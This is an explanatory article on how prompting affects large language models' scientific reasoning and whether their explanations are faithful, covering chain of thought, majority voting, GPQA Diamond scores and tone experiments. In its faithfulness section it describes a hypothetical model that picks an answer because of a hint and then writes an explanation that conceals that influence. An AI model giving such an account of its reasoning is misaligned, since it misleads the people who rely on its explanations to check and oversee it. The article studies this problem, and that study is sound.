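# Scientific reasoning in large language models: what prompting changes and whether the models' explanations are faithful

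## Answers, explanations and the process behind them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now answer graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, usually with a fluent explanation. Researchers have studied how much the wording of a request changes the quality of this scientific reasoning, and whether the explanation matches the process inside the model that produced the answer. The two topics overlap because asking for an explanation changes the wording of the request, which can change the answer.

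### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the prompt: the user's text, plus any standing instructions from the company that runs the model. The model turns the prompt into numbers, runs them through a fixed series of calculations and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A reply *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x* therefore has the probability

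p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the tokens before it and none after it. If a model has written "0.06 mol" in the middle of a calculation, later steps can take that number from the text instead of recomputing it. Words that come after the answer cannot have helped produce it.

A language model produces each token through calculations on billions of numbers, so no explanation in English could record every step. An explanation still has to get coarser facts right, such as which parts of the question affected the answer and which reasoning steps the result depended on. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity directly, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from it, such as the answer the model is about to give.

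### Where an explanation can stand

A direct answer is one the model gives without writing any reasoning first. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes step by step before its answer. One sentence in the prompt is often enough to produce it. For example, the test prompt in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public record of models' scores, includes an instruction to reason step by step and then name the single most likely option. Because the model chooses each token partly at random, ten runs of the same prompt can produce ten different chains of thought and several different answers. Researchers use this variation in majority voting, where they sample several chains and take the most common answer.

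A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer is already in the text. The explanation may accurately describe how the model reached the answer, or it may be an argument the model constructed to support it.

Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought, or trace, without being asked for one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model may explore alternatives at each step of the trace and backtrack from an unpromising path. Vals AI recorded about 10,500 tokens per question for Claude Opus 4.5 with its trace switched on and about 2,000 with it off. Users often see only a summary of the trace, followed by a reply that usually contains its own explanation. Nothing in the procedure forces the trace, the summary and the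 final explanation to agree.

A self-explanation is any account a model gives of its own answer, whether it comes before or after the answer. The term comes from Michelene Chi and colleagues, who in 1989 studied students working through physics examples and found that the better learners explained more of each example to themselves. People's reports of their own reasons can also be wrong. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who favoured the right-most of several identical pairs of stockings but never named position as a reason.

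### Plausible, valid, faithful, complete

A plausible explanation is one that convinces a reader, so plausibility depends partly on who is reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which technical vocabulary may convince a lay person, while a doctor reading the same text notices the flawed reasoning. A valid explanation has true facts and steps that support the answer, whether or not the model relied on them. A faithful explanation accurately represents the process that produced the answer, and a complete one mentions every factor that influenced the answer.

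A chemistry teacher can check an explanation's validity by working through the chemistry. Faithfulness and completeness depend on what happened inside the model, which knowledge of chemistry can't establish. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. If a model makes a mistake at the third step and writes that step down as it happened, the explanation is still faithful.

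The same authors doubt that models do this reliably. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same procedure as its answer and has no access to information about that procedure. This is a little too strong. In current designs, later tokens draw on the internal numbers that the model computed for earlier ones, so some record of the process remains available. Experiments are needed to show whether a model uses it. Their other concern, that asking for an explanation can alter the decision, is harder to dismiss. When this happens, the answer with an explanation and the answer without one come from different processes.

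Experimenters have no readable record of a model's true process to compare with its explanation, so they need a substitute. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. In the paper's illustration, a model assesses two patients for heart disease. Their profiles differ only in age, yet the model gives different answers. Age was therefore a determining factor, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The second patient's profile is a counterfactual question, a slightly changed version of a question that shows whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

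This test does not measure whether the explanation helped to produce the answer. In a post about the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues separate explanatory faithfulness, where the text describes the process behind the answer, from causal faithfulness, where the text is part of that process. A post-hoc explanation cannot have caused the answer but may correctly describe what did, while a chain of thought can help to cause the answer and still describe the process poorly. For example, a model might answer by recalling a similar problem, with its written steps serving only to trigger the recall. Deleting the steps would change the answer, even though the model did not use the calculation in them to reach it.

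Mayne and colleagues prefer the explanatory sense partly because they expect written reasoning to affect answers less once models can do more work in a single pass. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to catch its mistakes may care more about the causal sense, since a model cannot easily leave out text that its answer depends on.

### One answer, four explanations

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a chemistry question that illustrates these distinctions, taken from SciReas, their suite of science tests. In the question, 49 g of potassium chlorate (KClO₃) decomposes and gives off oxygen, which reacts with 10.8 g of an impure metal, of 20% purity, to form a metal oxide. The task is to find how much carbon will turn the oxide back into pure metal. Solvers can identify the metal from two clues, that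 it is amphoteric (it reacts with both acids and bases) and that it is among the most abundant metals in the Earth's crust. The options are (A) 0.72 g, (B) 0.36 g, (C) 0.48 g and (D) 0.06 g.

The decomposition comes first:

2 KClO₃ → 2 KCl + 3 O₂

A mole of potassium chlorate weighs 122.5 g, so 49 g is 0.4 mol and releases 0.6 mol of oxygen. The clues point to aluminium, at 27 g per mole. A fifth of 10.8 g is 2.16 g, or 0.08 mol. Aluminium burns according to

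4 Al + 3 O₂ → 2 Al₂O₃

so 0.08 mol of it needs only 0.06 mol of oxygen, a tenth of the supply, and yields 0.04 mol of oxide. The carbon then removes the oxygen:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

For 0.04 mol of oxide, this takes 0.06 mol of carbon, which is 0.72 g at 12 g per mole, option A. Li and colleagues print the model's working, which starts the same way. The last step assumes that the carbon leaves as carbon dioxide. If it left as carbon monoxide, the reaction would need twice as much carbon, 1.44 g, which is not among the options.

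Now imagine four runs, all of which end in option A.

In one run, the model computes these quantities in order and writes them down as it goes. If the mass of aluminium had been different, the model would have followed the written steps to a different answer, so the explanation is faithful as well as valid.

In another case, the prompt contains a hint, a remark that a chemistry professor favours A. The model picks A because of the remark and then writes out the same correct chemistry. If the professor had favoured C, the model would have picked C and written chemistry to support it. The explanation for A is valid, and a student could learn the method from it, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that led the model to its answer.

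The model can also reach the right option through incorrect chemistry. Suppose it assumes that all 0.6 mol of oxygen ends up in the oxide, calculates that 0.6 mol of carbon is needed to remove it, and gets 7.2 g. That isn't one of the options, so it picks 0.72 g because the digits match, and its explanation reports exactly these steps. The explanation is faithful but invalid, because the aluminium can take up only a tenth of the oxygen. It is still useful, since readers can see that the model got the answer by luck and would fail the same question without the options.

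In the remaining run, the answer depends on the assumption about carbon dioxide. The model does the full calculation, arrives at both 0.72 g and 1.44 g, and keeps 0.72 g because 1.44 g is not an option. Its explanation gives the calculation with carbon dioxide but omits that the model used the options to choose between the two figures. Everything in the explanation did influence the answer, so it is faithful but incomplete. If an examiner replaced one of the wrong options with 1.44 g, the answer might change, and a reader of the explanation would have had no reason to expect it.

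Three of these explanations could be identical word for word. A marker who checks the chemistry would give all three full marks, including the one that leaves out the professor's remark, and would fail the explanation that openly reports a bad calculation. Telling the cases apart requires changing the question, the hint or the options, or looking inside the model. The difference between incomplete and unfaithful is a matter of degree. An explanation is incomplete if it omits a minor influence and unfaithful if it omits the decisive one, but researchers do not all draw the line in the same place.

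### GPQA Diamond and the present level of models

Balachandran and colleagues note that developers very often report a new model's score on GPQA Diamond when they announce it. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in the full GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) set, aiming for questions that a web search would not answer. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly but no more than one in three non-experts did.

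In one question that Vals AI prints, a model must pick which of four energy gaps would let an observer tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. By the uncertainty principle, the shorter-lived state has an energy spread of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the 10⁻⁴ electronvolt gap is wide enough. The score depends only on the chosen letter, so a model gets the same credit whether its explanation is faithful, unfaithful or missing.

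Human scores on GPQA are easy to misread because they depend on who was tested and on which questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on GPQA as a whole, experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that became clear in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and over 30 minutes spent on average. Comparing a model's score on the Diamond subset with the experts' 65% therefore compares results on different sets of questions.

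The benchmark index LabIndex lists expert accuracy on Diamond itself as 81.3%. This figure overstates how well experts do, because questions were included only if experts had answered them correctly. (Taken literally, that condition would imply 100% accuracy, so the selection must have been looser than the usual summaries suggest.) Another index, Steel.dev, lists expert accuracy as about 69% on its Diamond page but does not identify the experts.

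| Who answered | Question set | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | GPQA as a whole | 34% | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| Experts in the field | GPQA as a whole | 65% | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| Experts in the field | GPQA Diamond | 81.3% | LabIndex |
| GPT-3.5 | GPQA Diamond | 30.6% | Vals AI |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | GPQA Diamond | 50.3% | Vals AI |
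| o1, an early reasoning model | GPQA Diamond | 73.2% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.6% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | Vals AI |

The test can hardly distinguish between the best models anymore. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that puts the highest realistic score at about 95%, because some 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed nine of the 198 questions, about as many as would be invalid at the low end of that range. By September 2026 Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

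Average scores hide differences between subjects. In 2025 Balachandran and colleagues found that all the reasoning models in their study did worse on the chemistry and biology questions, even though the models used more tokens on them. A model's score may also include answers that another model produced. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5, a safety mechanism passed about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were scientific questions from tests such as GPQA.

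Humanity's Last Exam leaves models more room for improvement. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors built it because models had passed 90% on older tests. It covers many disciplines besides the sciences, with multiple-choice and short-answer questions whose solutions are easy to verify but hard to find quickly online. The best model scored 8% in early 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. Scores are also high on newer science tests. thezvi's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, at 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Outside tests, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

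Many experiments on explanations used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, so their results are now dated. GPT-3.5 scored barely above guessing on Diamond, so its written reasoning was probably seldom valid, whether or not it was faithful. Mayne and colleagues describe a "vanishing signal problem" in which tests that look for reasoning errors, or for models that follow misleading cues, detect fewer cases as models improve. Fewer failures on such a test may mean that explanations have become more faithful, or only that models make fewer errors and are misled less often.

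## Step-by-step prompts compared with direct answers

A simple way to study prompting is to give a model the same questions twice, once asking for only the answer and once asking for reasoning first, and compare the scores. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the prompt or from the text it led the model to write. Most of these comparisons use mathematics, but enough include science questions to show roughly where the extra text improves scores.

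### The main methods

One physics question can illustrate all the methods. A sealed steel cylinder holds gas at 2 atmospheres and 27 °C, and the task is to find the pressure at 177 °C. At constant volume, pressure is proportional to absolute temperature. The temperature rises from 300 to 450 kelvin, so the answer is 3 atmospheres. A solver who forgets to convert from Celsius gets about 13 atmospheres.

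A direct-answer prompt contains the question and an instruction to reply with the answer alone. Models do not always comply, so careful experimenters check or limit the replies. In *To CoT or Not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) recorded where in each reply the answer appeared. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) cut most replies off after 32 tokens, which leaves little room for working. Without these precautions, a long reply may be counted as a direct answer. In *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), the prompt did not ask for reasoning, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model released as "non-thinking", still wrote an average of 445 tokens per GPQA Diamond question and over 9,000 per competition mathematics problem. Adding the command that turns reasoning off in related models hardly shortened its replies.

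Takeshi Kojima and colleagues introduced the "think step by step" prompt in 2022. *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2024) describes it as two calls to the model. The experimenter first sends the question and the opening words of a reply, "Let's think step by step", and the model continues the reply with intermediate steps. The experimenter then sends all of that text back, adding "So, the final answer is:", and the model completes the sentence.

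Another method is to put worked examples in the prompt. Two or three other gas problems, each with its steps and answer written out, come before the cylinder question, and the model tends to continue the pattern. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this to a teacher giving students sample questions and answers before an exam. In early arithmetic tests, examples with steps gave higher accuracy than the instruction alone, but somebody has to write the examples.

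The experimenter can ask the model to list the sub-questions that the main question depends on. For the cylinder, these might be whether the volume changes, what the temperatures are in kelvin and what their ratio is. The model answers them one at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and then combines the results. Researchers have also tried using this method to make explanations more faithful.

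A model can also start from the general principle, which is called step-back prompting. The user first asks, without giving the numbers, which law governs a gas in a rigid container. Once the model states the law, the user asks it to apply that law to the cylinder. This order is meant to settle the physics before the arithmetic starts, since correct arithmetic doesn't help if the formula is wrong.

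Majority voting can be combined with any of these prompts. The experimenter samples several replies, reads only the final answers and keeps the most common one.

Petruzzellis and colleagues compared several of the methods on program-generated formulas, so the results concern calculation, not science. On nested arithmetic, GPT-4 got 4% right when it answered directly and 8% after seeing three solved examples without steps. Accuracy rose to 29% with examples that explained the steps in words, 49% with the instruction "think step by step", and 58% with a vote over five such replies. Worked examples did worse than the bare instruction, the reverse of the early results. One possible reason, given in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, is that examples can hold back a more capable model by encouraging it to imitate them.

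### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that only two answers to the cylinder question ever come up, 3 atmospheres and 13 atmospheres, and that each sample is independently right with probability *p*. With five samples, the vote is right when at least three of them are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At *p* = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. At *p* = 0.4, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. If the model usually forgets to convert from Celsius, for example, voting makes it wrong more often.

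With two possible answers, voting improves accuracy only if the model is right more than 50% of the time. With four options, voting can help below 50% because the wrong answers can split the vote. For example, if a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, taking the most common of five answers raises its accuracy to 51%, with ties broken at random. Voting does the most harm when the model's wrong answers are concentrated on one option.

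These probabilities also apply to a single question, not to a whole test. A model that scores 60% on a test might have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case voting helps. Or it might always get the same 60% of questions right and miss the rest, in which case voting changes nothing.

Voting makes the model's usual answer even more common, but it doesn't show why the model gives that answer. In the earlier chemistry example, a professor's remark in the prompt led the model to option A. If that remark steers four samples in five towards A, a five-sample vote will return A 94% of the time, and each winning reply may contain correct chemistry without mentioning the professor. Agreement between samples is evidence that the model is consistent, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the model's stated reasons are the real ones.

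### Where written reasoning raised scores

By 2024 many researchers assumed that a chain of thought would help with almost any question that needed reasoning. To test this, Sprague and colleagues screened 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. They also ran their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets.

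In the published comparisons, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. The researchers do not count even that small difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation and a fair comparison would allow the alternative the same amount. Their own experiments followed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on school mathematics problems and almost none on common sense or reading comprehension.

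The most telling result for science comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. As much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step prompting came from the group with an equals sign. This is a rough way to detect calculation, since a question counted as mathematical even if the equals sign appeared only in the reply. Still, the sorting method is unlikely to have produced such a lopsided split if reasoning helped equally with all questions.

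An experiment to find out why step-by-step prompts help with calculation separated planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney counted 48 people and Kelly objects that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means recognizing that 48 is 1.2 times the true number, and execution means dividing 48 by 1.2 to get 40. A model first wrote its plan as a short Python program, or as logical statements for logic problems. It then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step. In another condition, a Python interpreter or a logic solver executed the plan instead.

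On many of the datasets, having a plan gave some of the improvement, but most of it came when the model also carried out the plan in writing. Having the external program carry out the plan usually worked even better. The written steps therefore seem to help mainly because a model calculates more accurately when it can write down intermediate results and refer back to them.

Sprague and colleagues ran this experiment only on mathematics and logic, so applying their results to science is an inference. Finding the speed of a stone that has fallen 45 metres takes one planning step, equating the potential energy lost with the kinetic energy gained, and then calculating √(2 × 9.8 × 45) ≈ 30 metres per second. Written steps should help with the calculation. Naming the enzyme that unwinds DNA during replication takes recall and no calculation, and a model that does not produce "helicase" at once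 has no obvious way to derive it. Many chemistry questions combine recall and calculation. In the potassium chlorate problem, identifying aluminium from its properties is mostly recall, and the rest is calculation. Published averages do not separate the two clearly, because the review counted physics questions as mathematics. The review also found a sizeable gain on ScienceQA, which covers the natural and social sciences, but had no breakdown by subject to explain it.

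Kurtulush repeated the comparison in 2026 and registered predictions in advance, though after seeing a few of the results. The predictions were based on the idea that a model can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to produce a token, so longer calculations have to go through the text. Three older models without reasoning training each answered 800 questions per test. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of about 60 points on two mathematics tests, 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Direct answers became less accurate as problems required more dependent steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed roughly level.

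The ARC-Challenge figure is weak evidence that reasoning does not help with science. The models already scored between 82% and 95% when answering directly, which left little room for improvement, and Kurtulush notes that they may have seen the questions during training.

### Harder questions in science and medicine

Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested ten prompts on six models in early 2023. They drew 198 questions equally from six datasets: two each on school-level science, medical exams and general knowledge. One prompt contained only the question and its options. The other nine asked for reasoning in various forms, including a detailed plan, a list of sub-questions, a dialogue between a professor and a student, and a critique of the model's own first answer. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 is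 chance and 1 is perfect.

GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the bare question, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.83 with a longer version that adds "to be sure we have the right answer". An automated search in earlier work had found the longer wording. Averaged over all six models, the score was 0.49 with the bare question and between 0.47 and 0.54 with the nine reasoning prompts.

These numbers do not support the abstract's description of the gains as robust. The confidence intervals for the bare question and the best prompt overlap, both for GPT-4 (0.64 to 0.79 against 0.77 to 0.90) and for the six-model average. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, especially when every prompt is tested on the same questions, and GPT-4's improvement is probably real. But its score of 0.83 is the best of nine attempts, so some of the improvement is likely luck. For Flan-T5, a smaller model from Google,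 only one reasoning prompt beat the bare question, by 0.01.

Results by subject are even less certain because each dataset contributed only 33 questions. On elementary science, "Let's think step by step" scored 0.79, against 0.84 for the bare question. On one medical exam, the average score stayed near 0.21 with every prompt, because most of the models knew too little medicine for any prompt to help. Models given the bare question were not told to avoid reasoning, so some of the supposedly direct answers in the baseline may have included it.

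More recent studies suggest that strong models gain more from step-by-step prompts than weak ones do. *QuantumBench* (2025) added "think step by step" to quantum physics questions for ten models without reasoning training. Some of the strongest, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max, improved most, while many of the weaker ones barely changed. In *WearableQA* (2026), which uses health data from wearable devices, Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points from a chain of thought on questions about a single signal and up to 14 on questions that combine several. Open-weight models gained only 2 or 3 points on average. This fits the finding about execution, since writing out steps helps only if the model can get most of them right. The averages from 2024, which include many weak models, may therefore understate what a strong model gains on difficult scientific calculations.

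### Models that reason without being asked

Reasoning models already work step by step without being told to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues, based on mathematics tests, that the instruction to "think step by step" may even interfere with how such a model tends to work. For these models, it is more useful to ask whether the reasoning trace helps at all and whether a longer trace helps more.

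In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested the value of the reasoning trace by forcing three open models to leave it empty. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 80.9% to 25.9% on competition mathematics, as the work on execution would predict. It also fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on trivia questions, which require no calculation. The three models lost an average of 6.9 points across two trivia sets. Ma and Hewitt suggest that a model can reach a fact by first recalling related ones, such as Australia's large cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital before answering Canberra.

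This complicates the division between physics calculation and biology recall. If the same holds for scientific facts, which the trivia sets covered only in part, a reasoning model may recall an enzyme more reliably after writing about the process it belongs to. However, these models learned to answer after reasoning, so part of the loss with an empty trace may come from the unfamiliar situation. The smallest of the three models lost less than one point on trivia.

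When Ma and Hewitt left the reasoning trace in place and added "think step by step", trivia scores rose by an average of 0.8 points. Mathematics scores fell slightly for the three open models and rose from 90.4% to 91.6% for GPT-5.2. The phrase once added tens of points, but it changes the scores of models that already reason by about one point.

Balachandran and colleagues ran nine models five times each on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the reasoning models scored more than 25 points lower in chemistry and biology than in physics. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many of the physics questions break down into several simple mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology questions depend more on knowledge or on subject-specific operations such as breaking down a chemical reaction. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the gap in scores does not show that reasoning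 helped more in physics, because the physics questions may have been easier for these models to begin with. The set also has only 19 biology questions, against 86 in physics and 93 in chemistry, so each biology question is worth about 5 points of the biology score.

Token use did not distinguish the better models from the worse ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o1 all scored between 76% and 78%, although Claude used three times as many tokens as o3-mini, which used twice as many as o1.

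The same study also compares GPT-4o, a conventional model, with the best reasoning model, but the scoring method can't distinguish good reasoning from guessing on four-option questions. GPT-4o had five attempts at each question and was credited if any of them was correct, while the reasoning model had one. GPT-4o scored only 3.5 points lower. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that conventional models can already produce reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's, if there were a way to select it. However, five random guesses would include the right letter on 76% of questions (1 − 0.75⁵).

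### Long chains and wrong answers

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, sampled 20 chains of thought for every question from each of four open reasoning models. For each question they compared the accuracy of the shortest chain, a random one and the longest. Because the comparison stays within one question, it isn't distorted by hard questions drawing longer chains. The results for GPQA Diamond were:

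| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

Choosing the longest chain was 5 to 13 points less accurate than choosing one at random. Choosing the shortest improved accuracy by at most 4 points, and not at all for the strongest model. The paper's headline figure, a gap of up to 34.5 points between the shortest and longest chains, comes from mathematics. An unusually long chain is therefore a warning sign, but an unusually short one is little evidence that the answer to a scientific question is correct.

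Longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of a wrong answer on the hardest questions, where readers would most want one. Hassid and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond questions into thirds by how often each model got them right. In the middle third, DeepSeek-R1 used about 10,900 tokens when it was right and 16,000 when it was wrong. In the hardest third, it used 17,900 in both cases, and the other three models' correct chains were slightly longer than their incorrect ones.

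The pattern does not show that length causes mistakes. Incorrect chains contained more words that mark a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". DeepSeek-R1 used 237 of them per incorrect chain and 122 per correct one. A model that cannot find a solution keeps trying other approaches, so the difficulty of a problem may produce both the length and the error. In the same study, a conventional 32-billion-parameter model trained on short, random or long chains for the same 1,000 problems scored 64.8%, 62.5% and 63.7% respectively on GPQA Diamond. Training on long chains did not lower the score compared with training on random ones, which makes it less likely that length itself causes the errors.

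Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut each reasoning chain off at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each point, and found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the final accuracy of six open models averaged 17 percentage points below their accuracy at that point, and 61% of their reasoning tokens came after it. On a mathematics set, the loss was under 2 percentage points.

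Much of the 17 points may come from using the best point in each chain as the reference, because that point is the maximum of many noisy measurements. If a chain's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout, measurements based on 16 answers each would still scatter by about 12 points either way, and the highest of 30 would typically be more than 20 points above the true value. This would affect mathematics less because accuracy there is often close to 100%, which leaves little room for scatter. The finding that most later steps leave accuracy unchanged is more reliable, so the model may have written much of the trace after it could already give its answer.

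### What a higher score leaves open

A step-by-step prompt gives the model a different instruction from a direct-answer prompt, and it also leads the model to write a chain of thought, which its final answer is then conditioned on. If the model is right more often with the step-by-step prompt, the cause could be the chain of thought or the instruction itself.

In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. On GPQA, this raised accuracy in 11 of 13 models compared with an ordinary direct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 49.2% to 57.1%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 38.2% to 43.6%, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from 43.6% to 58.7%. GPT-5.4-Mini gained less than one percentage point.

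The model writes the justification after the answer, so the justification can't have produced the answer, and the improvement remains if the experimenter cuts the justification off. Sin and colleagues propose that a model asked to justify its answer already computes some of what the justification will need while choosing the answer. Asking for a summary or a statement of confidence afterwards gave lower average scores than asking for a justification, which suggests that the kind of text the model is asked to write next matters. Whatever the mechanism, someone who saw only the higher score and the sensible explanation would naturally but wrongly credit the explanation for the improvement.

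Step-by-step reasoning can also raise scores in ways unrelated to its content. In *WearableQA*, each of the ten option letters was correct equally often, but the small model Llama-3.2-3B chose the same letter 51% of the time when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, its choices were spread almost evenly. Some of any resulting gain would come from reducing this bias toward one letter, even if the health reasoning in the chain was worthless.

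A gain of zero is just as hard to interpret. When Kurtulush gave the school science questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy was 90.5% with and without a chain of thought. The chain of thought corrected 39 wrong answers but also made 39 right answers wrong. On the other 720 or so questions, the result was the same either way, and the scores don't show whether the model used its written steps on any of them.

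## Personas, politeness and automatically optimised prompts

Much popular advice on prompting, such as to be polite or to open with "You are a world-class expert in physics", is unrelated to reasoning steps. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving the model a role. Developers can also use software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The claimed effects of these methods are often only a few percentage points, which can amount to two or three questions on a short test.

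### How large a difference has to be

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history. Some prompts opened with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and others with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions out of 50.

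Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a model that scores 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 points, so the margin is about 4 points either way. With 36 questions the standard error is 5 points and the margin about 10.

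The formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. For a model that gets 33 of 36 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 83% to an impossible 101%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 78% to 97%.

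Comparing two prompts on the same questions is more precise, because a hard question tends to be hard with either prompt. Only the questions whose result changes matter. If the prompts are equally good, each change is equally likely to favour either one, so six changes all favour the same prompt about 3% of the time, and five do about 6% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, a new prompt therefore has to correct at least six answers and spoil none, or correct more if it spoils some. Six questions are 3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but 17 on a test of 36 questions.

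Asking each question many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it adds no new questions. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly across the questions, even unlimited repetition would shrink the margin of error by only about 42%. Dobariya and Kumar based their significance tests on ten runs of the same 50 questions, so their low p-values are weak evidence of how rudeness would affect other questions. The result did not recur when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the same questions in a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. Neutral prompts, which had ranked in the middle the first time, ranked last.

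### Polite and commanding prompts

The second paper also used 570 questions from MMLU, and added flattery and death threats to the list of tones. The gap between the best and worst tone was about 2 points for GPT-4o and 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 11 points for GPT-5-nano and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two larger gaps are too big to be chance. Flash Lite answered 59 fewer questions correctly with flattery than with a neutral prompt, and GPT-5-nano did worst when threatened. Ordinary politeness changed each model's score by about 2 points or less.

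Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between modes of reasoning, and they call this speculative. A simpler possibility is that a model sometimes refuses to answer a threatening prompt, which would lower its score even if it reasoned just as well. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared three models. The significant effects were in humanities subjects such as philosophy, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed none.

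The most thorough test of politeness on science questions comes from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt specified the exact sentence in which to give the answer, and a second prompt dropped that instruction. The other two began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers then counted how many questions each model passed under three standards. GPT-4o's results were:

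| Prompt | Right all 100 times | Right at least 90 times | Right at least 51 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with answer format | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| No answer format | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| "Please answer" | 24% | 31% | 45% |
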